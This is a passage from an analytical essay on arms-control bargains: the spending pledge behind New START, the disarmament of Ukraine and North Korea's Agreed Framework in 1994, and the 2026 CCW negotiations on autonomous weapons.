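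The administration also had reasons to spend the money without a treaty. Its plan, *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010), says that the weapons budget had lost about 20 percent of its purchasing power in five years. A bipartisan commission had called for modernisation in 2009. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Linton Brooks, who had run the NNSA under President Bush, saying of the early 2010 request, "I'd have killed for that budget". In April, months before the final bargaining with Kyl, Defense Secretary Robert Gates called the request a credible plan.

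Breaking down the $85 billion narrows the disagreement. Holding the budget at its 2010 level of $6.4 billion would have cost $64 billion over the decade, so the promised increase was about $21 billion. Of that, $16 billion was already in the May plan. The November bargaining added only about $5 billion, and some of this was for expenses that would have come due anyway. Roughly a quarter of the $4.1 billion for the first five years was for contractors' pensions. The designs for two large facilities had also become more detailed, and their estimated costs had risen.

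The public record does not show whether the pledge was decisive. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes, so it would still have passed if six of its 13 Republican supporters had voted no. Three of the 13, including Bob Corker, had already backed it in committee in September, after the May plan but before the November increase. Alexander and Thad Cochran, the other Republican who signed the letter to Obama, explicitly tied their votes to the money. If those two and Corker had all voted no, the treaty would still have had 68 votes. The pledge was decisive only if at least four more Republicans' votes depended on it.

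Alexander also cited inspections of Russian warheads, the military's assurances about missile defence, and the support of the last six Republican secretaries of state. He and Corker both represented Tennessee, where the government planned to build one of the large facilities, a uranium plant then expected to cost between $4.2 billion and $6.5 billion.

Both readings can be right, because a promise to spend money that the government would have spent anyway can still win votes. Republican senators had reason to doubt that a Democratic president who favoured disarmament would keep funding warheads for a decade. Obama's public commitment may have mattered a great deal to them, even if he gave up little by making it. The pledge probably did more to win votes than to raise spending above what the administration had planned by May.

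### What Congress paid

Obama could promise to request the money, but Congress had to approve it. In February 2011, days after the treaty took effect, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee introduced a bill that would have cut the weapons request by $312 million. House Republicans sought a cut of almost $600 million the next year, according to *Fact Sheet* (Reif, 2013), published by an advocacy group that supported the treaty. Congress restored some of the money each time. A general budget law in August 2011 put further pressure on defence spending.

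The administration also changed its plans. In 2012 it delayed a new plutonium facility by at least five years, partly because other projects had become more expensive. For 2014 it requested about $7.9 billion, less than the $8.4 billion in its 2010 plan. Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee accused Obama of breaking his promise and tried to block money for carrying out the treaty. Reif replies that their own party had started the cuts. Obama had also promised Republicans to work towards all four phases of a missile defence system in Europe, but in 2013 his administration dropped the fourth.

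The senators could not take back their votes. Drezner's warning about delivering first also applies inside a government when one institution makes a promise that another must fund.

Spending later overtook the plan. The amounts Congress approved come from two reports, Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations* (2018) and another by the Congressional Research Service (2020):

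| Fiscal year | Planned in November 2010 | Approved by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $8.9–9.0 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2018 | $9.2–9.3 billion | $10.6 billion |
| 2019 | $9.4–9.6 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 2020 | $9.4–9.8 billion | $12.5 billion |

Over these four years Congress approved about $6 billion more than the plan called for, under a president who had promised the treaty's supporters nothing. This is some evidence that the spending did not depend on the treaty. But projects started under the 2010 plan later needed money to finish, so the extra spending does not show what Congress would have approved without the pledge.

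### After the limits expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after one five-year extension. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, but the Chinese government refused.

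The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start talks quickly. By late September its spokesman was complaining that the talks should have started "yesterday", as *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports. Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and did not mention reducing their arsenals, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

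The US Navy has begun loading more missiles onto some of its submarines, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that Congress approved $20.4 billion for the NNSA's weapons work in 2026, more than three times the 2010 amount before adjusting for inflation, and that the agency has requested $27.4 billion for 2027. The law already calls for enough capacity to make 80 plutonium cores for warheads a year, and a bill approved by a House committee would raise the goal to at least 180 by 2050. China's growing arsenal and worse relations with Russia explain much of this expansion, so the promise made in 2010 can't account for all of it.

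### Paying with more of what the treaty limits

Negotiators find this kind of inducement convenient because it often needs no new source of money. The governments that gave Russia extra allowances did not have to ask their taxpayers for anything. Obama did have to ask for money, but for an agency whose budget many senators already wanted to increase.

The two inducements posed different risks to their treaties. Russia's allowances permitted emissions, and Russia could sell them to countries that would otherwise have had to make cuts. The American pledge of money did not permit any extra warheads. Gates argued that the United States could not safely reduce its stockpile without either modernising it or resuming nuclear tests. If he was right, the money made the treaty's lower limit easier to accept.

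That argument works as long as the limit lasts. Until the limit expired in February 2026, newer facilities could help the United States maintain its warheads but could not raise the number it was allowed to deploy. Now they can help it build a larger arsenal. An AI treaty that won over a reluctant country with extra compute would carry the same risk, because the chips would still work after the treaty ended.

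Kyoto's surplus was easier to contain than spending on a weapons plant, because an allowance has value only under the rules that created it. Governments could refuse to buy surplus allowances, restrict their use and cancel part of any new surplus. To close a weapons plant it has paid for, a government must persuade the legislators who wanted it built. In 1997, governments could have avoided much of the trouble with Kyoto's surplus by using a more recent baseline for Russia or by barring it from selling its spare allowances, although Russia might then have refused to accept a limit.

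## Ukraine and North Korea: two nuclear bargains of 1994

START I, the 1991 treaty that New START later replaced, took more than three years to come into force. Ukraine, which was not yet independent when the American and Soviet presidents signed the treaty, held it up for much of that time. Ukraine stopped blocking it in December 1994, after securing reactor fuel, debt relief, money to dismantle missiles and a written promise from Russia to respect its borders. Six weeks earlier, North Korea had agreed to stop producing plutonium in return for oil and two nuclear reactors.

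Ukraine handed over every nuclear warhead, and in 2014 Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years, then resumed it and tested a bomb in 2006.

### How Ukraine came to hold up START I

START I required the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their long-range warheads from more than 10,000 each to 6,000. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The American secretary of state, James Baker, wanted Russia to be the only one of the four to remain a nuclear power. In May 1992 all four countries signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made them parties to START I. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time".

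Russia's parliament made START I depend on that promise. It approved the treaty at the end of 1992 but would not let it take effect until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the NPT (Pifer 2011, *The Trilateral Process*). Belarus joined in 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994, so only Ukraine was still holding up the treaty. Russia's condition had given Ukraine a formal veto. Ukraine also had a de facto veto, because nobody could remove the warheads without its cooperation.

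The Americans had reasons to hurry. START II, a 1993 treaty with deeper cuts, could not take effect before START I. They also wanted the matter settled before a 1995 conference that would decide whether to extend the NPT.

Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, used its veto in November 1993. It ratified START I on the understanding that Ukraine had to give up only 42 percent of the warheads on its territory, which would have left it with about 1,100. It also demanded security guarantees, financial help and compensation for warheads that had already gone to Russia. The American government would not accept this as ratification, but a former Ukrainian diplomat whom Pifer cites saw it as a statement of what Ukraine wanted in return for its consent.

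### What Ukraine held and could not use

Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles, which could carry 1,240 warheads, and 44 long-range bombers armed with cruise missiles. Altogether it had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. Another 2,500 or so tactical warheads, intended for shorter ranges, had gone to Russia by May 1992.

Ukraine could not have launched these weapons by itself, even though they were on its territory. Both governments said that a launch required orders from Russian headquarters and from Ukraine's president, according to Pifer. The Cato Institute quotes an official American history that puts launch authority in Moscow alone. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that Mariana Budjeryn, who wrote a book about Ukraine's disarmament, also concludes that Kyiv lacked operational control.

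Ukraine did have physical possession of the warheads. American officials had assumed that Russian troops were helping to guard the storage bunkers, but in autumn 1993 they discovered that only Ukrainian troops were there. The Russians seemed unconcerned. They had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads, and their officers trusted Ukrainians they had served with in the Soviet forces. Some American officials thought that Ukraine might also be able to gain control of the missiles.

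Soon after independence, Ukrainian officials had asked the officers in charge of the missiles what an independent nuclear force would need. Warheads lasted no more than 10 to 15 years, and many of Ukraine's would expire by the end of the 1990s. Ukraine had no test site, no data from Soviet tests and no supply of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts an explosion and decays over time. Filling these gaps would have cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions, and the economy was collapsing.

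The government kept this review quiet. Pifer suggests that publishing it might have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position by showing the Americans and Russians how poor its alternative to a deal was. They could see that the warheads were ageing, but they could not be sure that Ukraine's leaders had decided against keeping them, and some members of the Rada were openly arguing for keeping them.

### What Ukraine received

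Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk set out most of what Ukraine would receive for giving up its nuclear weapons in the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), which they signed in Moscow. Russia would dismantle the strategic warheads, dilute their highly enriched uranium for use in power stations, and compensate Ukraine with reactor fuel. The United States would help pay for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers. Russia separately agreed to write off some of Ukraine's energy debts.

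| What Ukraine received | Value | In return for |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel from Russia | about $1 billion | uranium in the strategic warheads |
| Relief from energy debts to Russia | $400–520 million | uranium in the tactical warheads |
| American dismantlement aid | at least $175 million at first | destroying missiles, silos and bombers |
| Security assurances | no agreed value | joining the NPT without nuclear weapons |

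The $1 billion is the least certain of these figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Transfers Its Last Nuclear Warhead to Russia* lists it separately from the fuel. But the Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament* describes it as future profits from the warheads' uranium, so adding it to the value of the fuel would probably count the same uranium twice. The fuel helped generate Ukraine's electricity for the next decade, according to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024).

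American aid soon grew. By March 1994 the United States intended to give Ukraine $700 million, including support for economic and political reform. In 1997 it added $47 million for destroying the remaining silos and delivery vehicles, according to the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1997).

Ukraine owed Russia $1.5–2 billion for natural gas, but the American negotiator Strobe Talbott argued that Russia had little prospect of collecting it. If he was right, the debt relief cost Russia less than its face value and was also worth less than that to Ukraine.

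Russia compensated Ukraine for tactical warheads that Russia already had. Ukraine had sent them away in 1992 without agreeing on a price, and at first Russia refused to pay for them. It changed its mind because Ukraine still held the strategic warheads and would not sign an agreement without compensation for both.

Yeltsin made this commitment in a private letter because his government feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. Baker had hesitated to offer security assurances in 1992 for a similar reason. Kravchuk also used a private letter to promise that all the warheads would be gone by 1 June 1996, because he did not want to defend that date in the Rada.

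Recognition mattered to Ukraine too. Russia had taken over the Soviet Union's international status, and Ukraine wanted other countries to acknowledge it as a successor state with its own claim. In *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, Budjeryn told Giacomo (2022) that recognition that the warheads were Ukraine's to give up was as important as the goods it received.

Most of the payment was compensation rather than a reward for making a threat. Ukraine had inherited the weapons, their uranium had a market value, and destroying the silos cost money. In July 1990, before anyone offered to pay, Ukraine's parliament had declared that the country would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. But that declaration also suggests that Ukraine might eventually have given up its weapons for less, so it probably delayed in 1992 and 1993 partly to get a larger payment.

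Russia and Ukraine carried out their sides of the bargain in parallel. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads and Russia was to supply fuel containing 100 tons of uranium. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start, so the United States advanced it $60 million from a separate contract to buy Russian uranium. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994, and the fuel had begun to arrive by April.

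In May 1996 a dispute over the debt relief threatened to stop the final shipments. The two governments resolved it, and the last two trains left Ukraine on 31 May, a day before the deadline. Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in October 2001.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine joined the NPT at a summit in Budapest on 5 December 1994. Ukraine's parliament had voted 301 to 8 to join, but its resolution called Ukraine an owner of nuclear weapons, which the Russians would not accept. Hours before the ceremony, American and Ukrainian negotiators agreed on a diplomatic note making clear that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state. START I came into force that morning.

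At the same ceremony Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. They promised to:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- refrain from the threat or use of force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows;
- refrain from using economic coercion to gain advantages over it;
- seek immediate UN Security Council action if it faced aggression with nuclear weapons;
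- never use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power;
- consult if a question arose about any of these commitments.

The memorandum committed nobody to defend Ukraine and set no penalty for breaking it. Baker had agreed to assurances only if they repeated what the United States had already promised elsewhere. Neither his officials nor Clinton's wanted a treaty that would need the Senate's approval. Budjeryn says the Ukrainians had asked for a binding treaty or stated consequences for a breach, but the consultation clause was the only new commitment they got.

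American officials wrote "assurances" because "guarantees" implied the kind of commitment they had made to NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian each use one word for both, so when the delegations compared translations of the Trilateral Statement in January 1994, the Americans stated for the record that the word meant "assurances", and the other two delegations agreed.

Russia's permanent seat further weakened the promise to go to the Security Council, because it lets Russia veto any resolution against itself.

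### What happened to the promise

Russian troops seized Crimea in early 2014. The signatories arranged to meet in Paris on 5 March under the consultation clause. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend, and the American and British ministers issued a statement supporting Ukraine's sovereignty. Russia then annexed Crimea and fought in the eastern region of Donbas. That October, Ukraine registered the 20-year-old agreement with the United Nations as *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994). Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022.

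*Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024), published by CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, points out that the United States and Britain did not break their own commitments. During the negotiations, American officials told the Ukrainians that the United States would act if Russia broke its commitments, but would not send troops. In the three years to December 2024, the United States gave Ukraine well over $100 billion in military and financial assistance.

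That is far more than the memorandum required, but the memorandum may have had little to do with it. Washington had its own reasons for opposing a Russian victory. Budjeryn complained in April 2022 that Washington had never presented its military aid as owed to Ukraine under the memorandum.

Ukraine's foreign ministry called the memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness in strategic security decision-making" (Kyiv Independent, 2024). A year later, during talks on ending the war, the foreign minister said that Ukraine no longer trusted "empty pledges" (Euromaidan Press, *We do not trust empty pledges anymore*, 2025).

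### Giving up leverage for a promise

Suppose the upstream town agrees to demolish its factory in return for three million and a promise that the other towns will never divert the main road away from the town. Paying in instalments can protect the money but not the promise, because the other towns have to keep the promise every year and the upstream town has nothing left to withhold once the factory is gone.

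Ukraine could stop the trains carrying warheads to Russia if fuel or debt relief failed to arrive, and Russia delivered both. Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to last indefinitely, but Ukraine gave up its means of responding to a breach when it gave up the warheads. Ukraine had already seen how much this leverage mattered, because Russia agreed to pay for the tactical warheads only while Ukraine still had others to hand over.

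After that, the promise would last only as long as Russia stood to lose more than it gained by breaking it. A defence commitment from the United States or penalties agreed in advance might have increased those losses. Ukraine could also have kept some warheads, but Russia and the United States would not have signed that agreement.

CISAC thinks Ukrainian negotiators would almost certainly have demanded firmer guarantees if they had foreseen Russia's invasions of 2014 and 2022. The Americans and British were unwilling to provide them, so the talks would have stalled. If so, the parties were able to agree partly because they underestimated the danger.

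### Whether Ukraine could have kept the weapons

Ukraine gave up less security than the size of its arsenal suggests. Budjeryn notes that Ukraine's intercontinental missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, too long to threaten most of Russia. Ukraine had the technical ability to establish control over them, but it would then have had to replace the ageing warheads, and it had no facilities for making new ones.

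Trying to keep the weapons would also have been dangerous. According to CISAC, a Russian first strike could have destroyed most of them and left Russia with enough of its own to devastate Ukraine. A nuclear-armed Ukraine would have lost Western aid and cheap loans, and Russia might have attacked it in the 1990s, when it had no Western support. In her book, quoted in Responsible Statecraft (2023), Budjeryn doubts that Ukraine would still be a country.

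Nobody can test these claims, but the evidence on cost and upkeep comes from the officers who ran the missiles, and it strongly suggests that Ukraine could not have sustained an arsenal. It does not settle whether Ukraine got enough in return for the weapons. Yuri Kostenko, who led Ukraine's negotiations with Russia in 1993, argues that it could have secured a better deal. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* calls his argument "robust".

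Kostenko's argument is more convincing about money than about security. Ukraine might have got more aid by waiting, since the Americans wanted START I in force. But two American administrations had refused to offer a defence treaty, and the warheads became less useful every year, which weakened Ukraine's bargaining position. Ukraine also needed the deal, because Russian nationalists' success in the December 1993 parliamentary election had made Ukrainian officials more anxious not to face Moscow without Western friends.

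### North Korea's notice of withdrawal

North Korea had built its own nuclear programme. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carry out the required inspections until 1992. It declared that it had once separated about 90 grams of plutonium, but the inspectors found signs that it had separated more. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. On 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the treaty.

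North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, after the United States agreed to talks. In May 1994 it began removing about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors take the measurements they needed to work out how much plutonium it had already produced. The rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs.

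The United States prepared to seek sanctions and considered an air strike. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, where North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, offered to freeze the programme. On 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva. It set out a sequence of exchanges:

1. North Korea would freeze the Yongbyon reactor, two larger ones under construction and the plant for extracting plutonium, with IAEA inspectors watching.
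2. The United States would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was ready.
3. An international consortium would build two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003. This type is less convenient for making bomb material and would have needed imported fuel.
4. Once much of that work was complete, but before the main nuclear components arrived, North Korea would let the IAEA investigate its past plutonium production.
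5. North Korea would dismantle the frozen facilities by the time the consortium finished both reactors.

The two governments also promised to reduce barriers to trade and move towards normal diplomatic relations.

In Harstad's terms, the oil was rent for the freeze, and the reactors were the price of ending the programme permanently. The oil was supposed to replace the energy that North Korea gave up, but the baseline was generous, since its working reactor had a capacity of only five megawatts. The two unfinished reactors would have added 250. The new reactors were to provide about 2,000 megawatts, nearly eight times the capacity of those three combined.

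### What each side delivered

IAEA inspectors confirmed the freeze in November 1994 and stayed at Yongbyon until the end of 2002. North Korea produced no plutonium there in those eight years. American technicians sealed the 8,000 rods in canisters, but the canisters remained in North Korea.

Oil deliveries ran from January 1995 to November 2002, though they were often late. Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the agreement was signed and were reluctant to fund it. The United States spent about $400 million on the consortium, mainly for oil. The reactors were to cost about $4.6 billion, and South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of that.

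The consortium broke ground in August 1997 and poured the first concrete for a reactor building in August 2002, when the project should have been nearly finished. North Korea caused some of the delay. It objected for months to a South Korean reactor design, and work stalled after one of its submarines landed commandos in South Korea in 1996. North Korea also had a grievance about sanctions, because the United States did not ease most trade restrictions until 2000.

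In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly confronted North Korean officials with evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. The Americans reported that the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied that they had. The consortium suspended its oil shipments in November.

North Korea then removed the IAEA's seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and, on 10 January 2003, announced that it was leaving the NPT. It restarted the reactor in February and extracted plutonium from the stored rods. The consortium abandoned the new reactors a few months before North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

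### The later bargains

Several later negotiations covered the same ground:

| Date | North Korea's offer | What it would receive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Abandon all nuclear weapons and programmes | Energy aid, a pledge that the United States would not attack, and talks about a reactor later | Stalled in a dispute over about $25 million frozen in a Macau bank; first test in 2006 |
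| February 2007 | Close and disable Yongbyon, and declare all its programmes | One million tonnes of oil, or the equivalent | About three-quarters delivered; talks failed over verification |
| February 2012 | Pause nuclear and long-range missile tests, and enrichment at Yongbyon | 240,000 tonnes of food | North Korea launched a rocket in April; no food delivered |
| February 2019 | Dismantle Yongbyon | An end to the main UN sanctions | No agreement |

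The 2007 deal came closest to success. North Korea closed the reactor and blew up its cooling tower in June 2008, and the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. But the two sides could not agree on how inspectors would check North Korea's declaration. In 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors again and carried out a second nuclear test.

North Korea has conducted six nuclear tests, the last in 2017. In 2022 it passed a law confirming its status as a nuclear power, and its leader, Kim Jong Un, called that status irreversible. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the country had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more.

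### Did payment fail, or did the payers?

Critics argue that payment in these bargains rewarded threats, and the order of events gives them some support. The United States opened talks within three months of North Korea's withdrawal notice in 1993, and the payers promised a million tonnes of oil four months after North Korea's first nuclear test. In 1998 North Korea asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect a suspicious tunnel. It later dropped that demand and granted access alongside a new round of food aid, which Washington said was unconnected. The inspectors found the tunnel empty.

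But payment cannot explain why the programme existed. North Korea's reactor had been running since 1986, years before anyone offered oil, and five of its six nuclear tests took place after the last fuel shipments under the 2007 deal. A government that wanted bombs only to trade them for aid would probably have slowed down when the aid stopped. North Korea did use its programme to extract payments, but it also appears to have wanted the weapons for its security.

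Defenders of the Agreed Framework reply that the freeze worked and the payers failed to deliver. The chronology supports them on plutonium. The freeze lasted while the oil arrived, and North Korea ended it within weeks of the oil shipments being suspended. The two larger reactors also deteriorated so badly during those years that North Korea never finished them. American officials had feared that these reactors would eventually produce enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The agreement cost the United States roughly $50 million a year, which was cheap for this result.

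The enrichment programme is harder to reconcile with that defence. North Korea had promised in the Agreed Framework to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment. It probably obtained centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan in the late 1990s, while it was still receiving the oil.

By then the reactors were already well behind schedule. North Korea may have started enrichment as insurance against a broken promise, or it may always have meant to keep a second route to the bomb. The dates fit either explanation, and they fit either a "limited" or a "greedy" spoiler in Stedman's terms, which illustrates why Greenhill and Major distrust such labels.

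In 2002 the payers caught North Korea working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. They suspended the oil shipments, which lost them the freeze on plutonium production. Enrichment was still years from producing much material, while the spent fuel rods already held enough plutonium for several bombs. Continuing to pay would have rewarded a violation, but the payers stopped without a plan for securing the rods.

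### Comparing the two bargains

| | Ukraine | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| **Order of delivery** | Warheads and fuel moved together; Russia's promise had to last indefinitely | Freeze and oil first; reactors, full inspection and dismantlement years later |
| **Verification** | Both governments could count warheads as they left, and Ukrainians monitored their dismantling in Russia | Inspectors watched the frozen facilities but could not search for hidden ones |
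| **Reversibility** | Almost none after June 1996 | North Korea restarted the reactor within about three months |
| **Repeat demands** | None backed by nuclear weapons after the final transfer | North Korea put Yongbyon on the table again in 2007, 2012 and 2019 |

The exchange of warheads for fuel worked well because each shipment was small and final. If Russia had stopped supplying fuel after the first 200 warheads, Ukraine would still have had about 1,700. Under the Agreed Framework, the most valuable steps came last. North Korea had to wait years for its reactors, the United States had to wait as long to learn how much plutonium North Korea had made, and each side could use the other's delay to justify its own.

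Verification was also easier in Ukraine than in North Korea. Warheads on trains were easy to count, and the Russian military let Ukrainians watch them being dismantled, which Pifer describes as a nearly unprecedented step. Seals and cameras at Yongbyon could confirm that a known reactor was idle, but could not rule out centrifuges elsewhere in North Korea.

The 8,000 spent fuel rods were North Korea's closest equivalent to Ukraine's warheads. If the payers had bought the rods and shipped them abroad in the first few years, North Korea would have had to run its reactor again before it could make more plutonium. North Korea might have asked a high price, since the rods were its insurance in case the promised reactors were never delivered.

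Russia's invasion has made that insurance look wiser. Budjeryn thinks security assurances are now much less useful for persuading countries to disarm, and asks what anyone could promise North Korea. North Korea could restart its reactor, so the payers had to buy the same restraint more than once. Ukraine had given up its weapons for good, so it could not ask to be paid again or take them back when Russia broke its promise.

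## Autonomous weapons talks: weaker wording in exchange for consensus

Ukraine and North Korea received fuel and money for restraint on nuclear weapons. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the states that want limits have instead accepted weaker wording. To keep the United States, Russia and a few others from blocking consensus, they accepted a draft with several safeguards removed, gave up the verb "negotiate" and put off deciding whether the result will be binding.

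An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own after someone activates it. As A News explains, the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone that searches an area and strikes whatever matches a stored description of a tank is an autonomous weapon, but one that a pilot steers onto a target is not.

### A convention in which every member can say no

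Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few other subjects, but not autonomous weapons.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, which gives each a formal veto over the agenda, the instructions to experts and the final text. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, which relays a Guardian report, attributes the lack of new CCW law regulating weapons in the past 30 years to this rule. The parties added a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

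In 2021 a majority of the 125 parties at the time said for the first time that they wanted curbs on autonomous weapons, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. The United States and Russia opposed them, and that year's conference ended with a vague statement about considering possible measures. Two years later the parties gave a group of government experts a more specific task. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), the group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let the experts draft the contents of a treaty without the parties having to call it one.

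The parties could also block on procedural matters. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4* records that in 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if non-governmental observers spoke once each, informally, after the states had finished. The parties held their 2025 annual meeting in a shortened format without a general debate. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

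### What disappeared from the experts' draft

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* summarises a Washington Post account of the last day, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. American and Russian diplomats reportedly spent nearly 15 hours revising the text and removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, a provision on ethics, and a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch separately blamed the same two countries for weakening the text, and said it had also lost its references to explainability and traceability, which help investigators work out why a weapon chose its target.

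Automatic transcripts of the meetings support much of this. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presenting a revised draft on 3 September. He had removed one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", and changing it to "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Armenia's delegate welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability that day, so those were still in it.

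The following week, at a meeting to prepare for the review conference, Brazil's delegate said the final report had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version. Ireland regretted the removal of ethical perspectives and of legal reviews for modified weapons. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement for a human to authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. These statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

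None of these delegates named the countries responsible. Austria's delegate came closest, complaining that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegate said the group had not had enough time to agree on several issues, including the review of modified systems. The transcripts therefore confirm most of the reported deletions, but they do not show who asked for them or clearly confirm the one about human review of AI-selected targets.

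In March, Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. On 3 September, Switzerland called the draft a minimum and said further cuts could endanger the whole package, while Brazil said further dilution would be untenable. Both countries then let the weaker version pass. Anyone seeking more changes in November could conclude that these states preferred a weak text to none.

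The report did keep some substance. It says that complying with the law of war requires control and human judgment, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Its definition also covers any weapon *capable* of selecting and engaging targets by itself. According to a UN transcript, the chair put on record that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. Under such a definition, a manufacturer could have tried to exclude its drone by claiming it was mainly for reconnaissance. But the report is not binding, and Turkey stated for the record that the work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

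### Six days in Geneva

In October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference launch negotiations on a legally binding agreement, as WFTV's *Killer drones face a reckoning as UN conference of nations considers rules* reports. They wanted to finish the negotiations within a year. The same month 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

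The number of supporters depends on how support is defined. In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) listed over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 parties to the convention, a bare majority of its members. During the conference it counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, and InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) gives about 100.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November and halted before noon. Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups join the debate, and the parties could not adopt an agenda. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end, much as it had in 2024, and no other state supported this. Campaigners suggested that Russia hoped to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

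The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, moved the talks into informal sessions. Stop Killer Robots later complained that observers could not attend many of the discussions. Russia thus got much of what it had demanded without anyone agreeing to it.

On Thursday the Russian delegation repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were deliberately dragging out the talks, while the Americans wanted a statement everyone could accept. The Americans proposed spending five years discussing non-binding guidelines, as WUWM's *Killer robots* reports. France tried to win support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

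The delegates announced a compromise at about 4:30 on Saturday morning. The arguments over procedure had kept them from agreeing on a formal review of the convention's existing protocols, one of the conference's main jobs.

### What the compromise gave away

The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and then recommend what legal form it should take.

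| | The seven states' proposal | What opponents wanted | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Negotiate an agreement | No use of the word "negotiate" (some delegations); further discussion (Russia) | "Elaborate" an instrument |
| **Time** | One year | Five years (United States) | Two years |
| **Legal force** | Binding | Non-binding guidelines (United States); no additional restrictions (Russia) | Undecided, with a recommendation due in 2028 |

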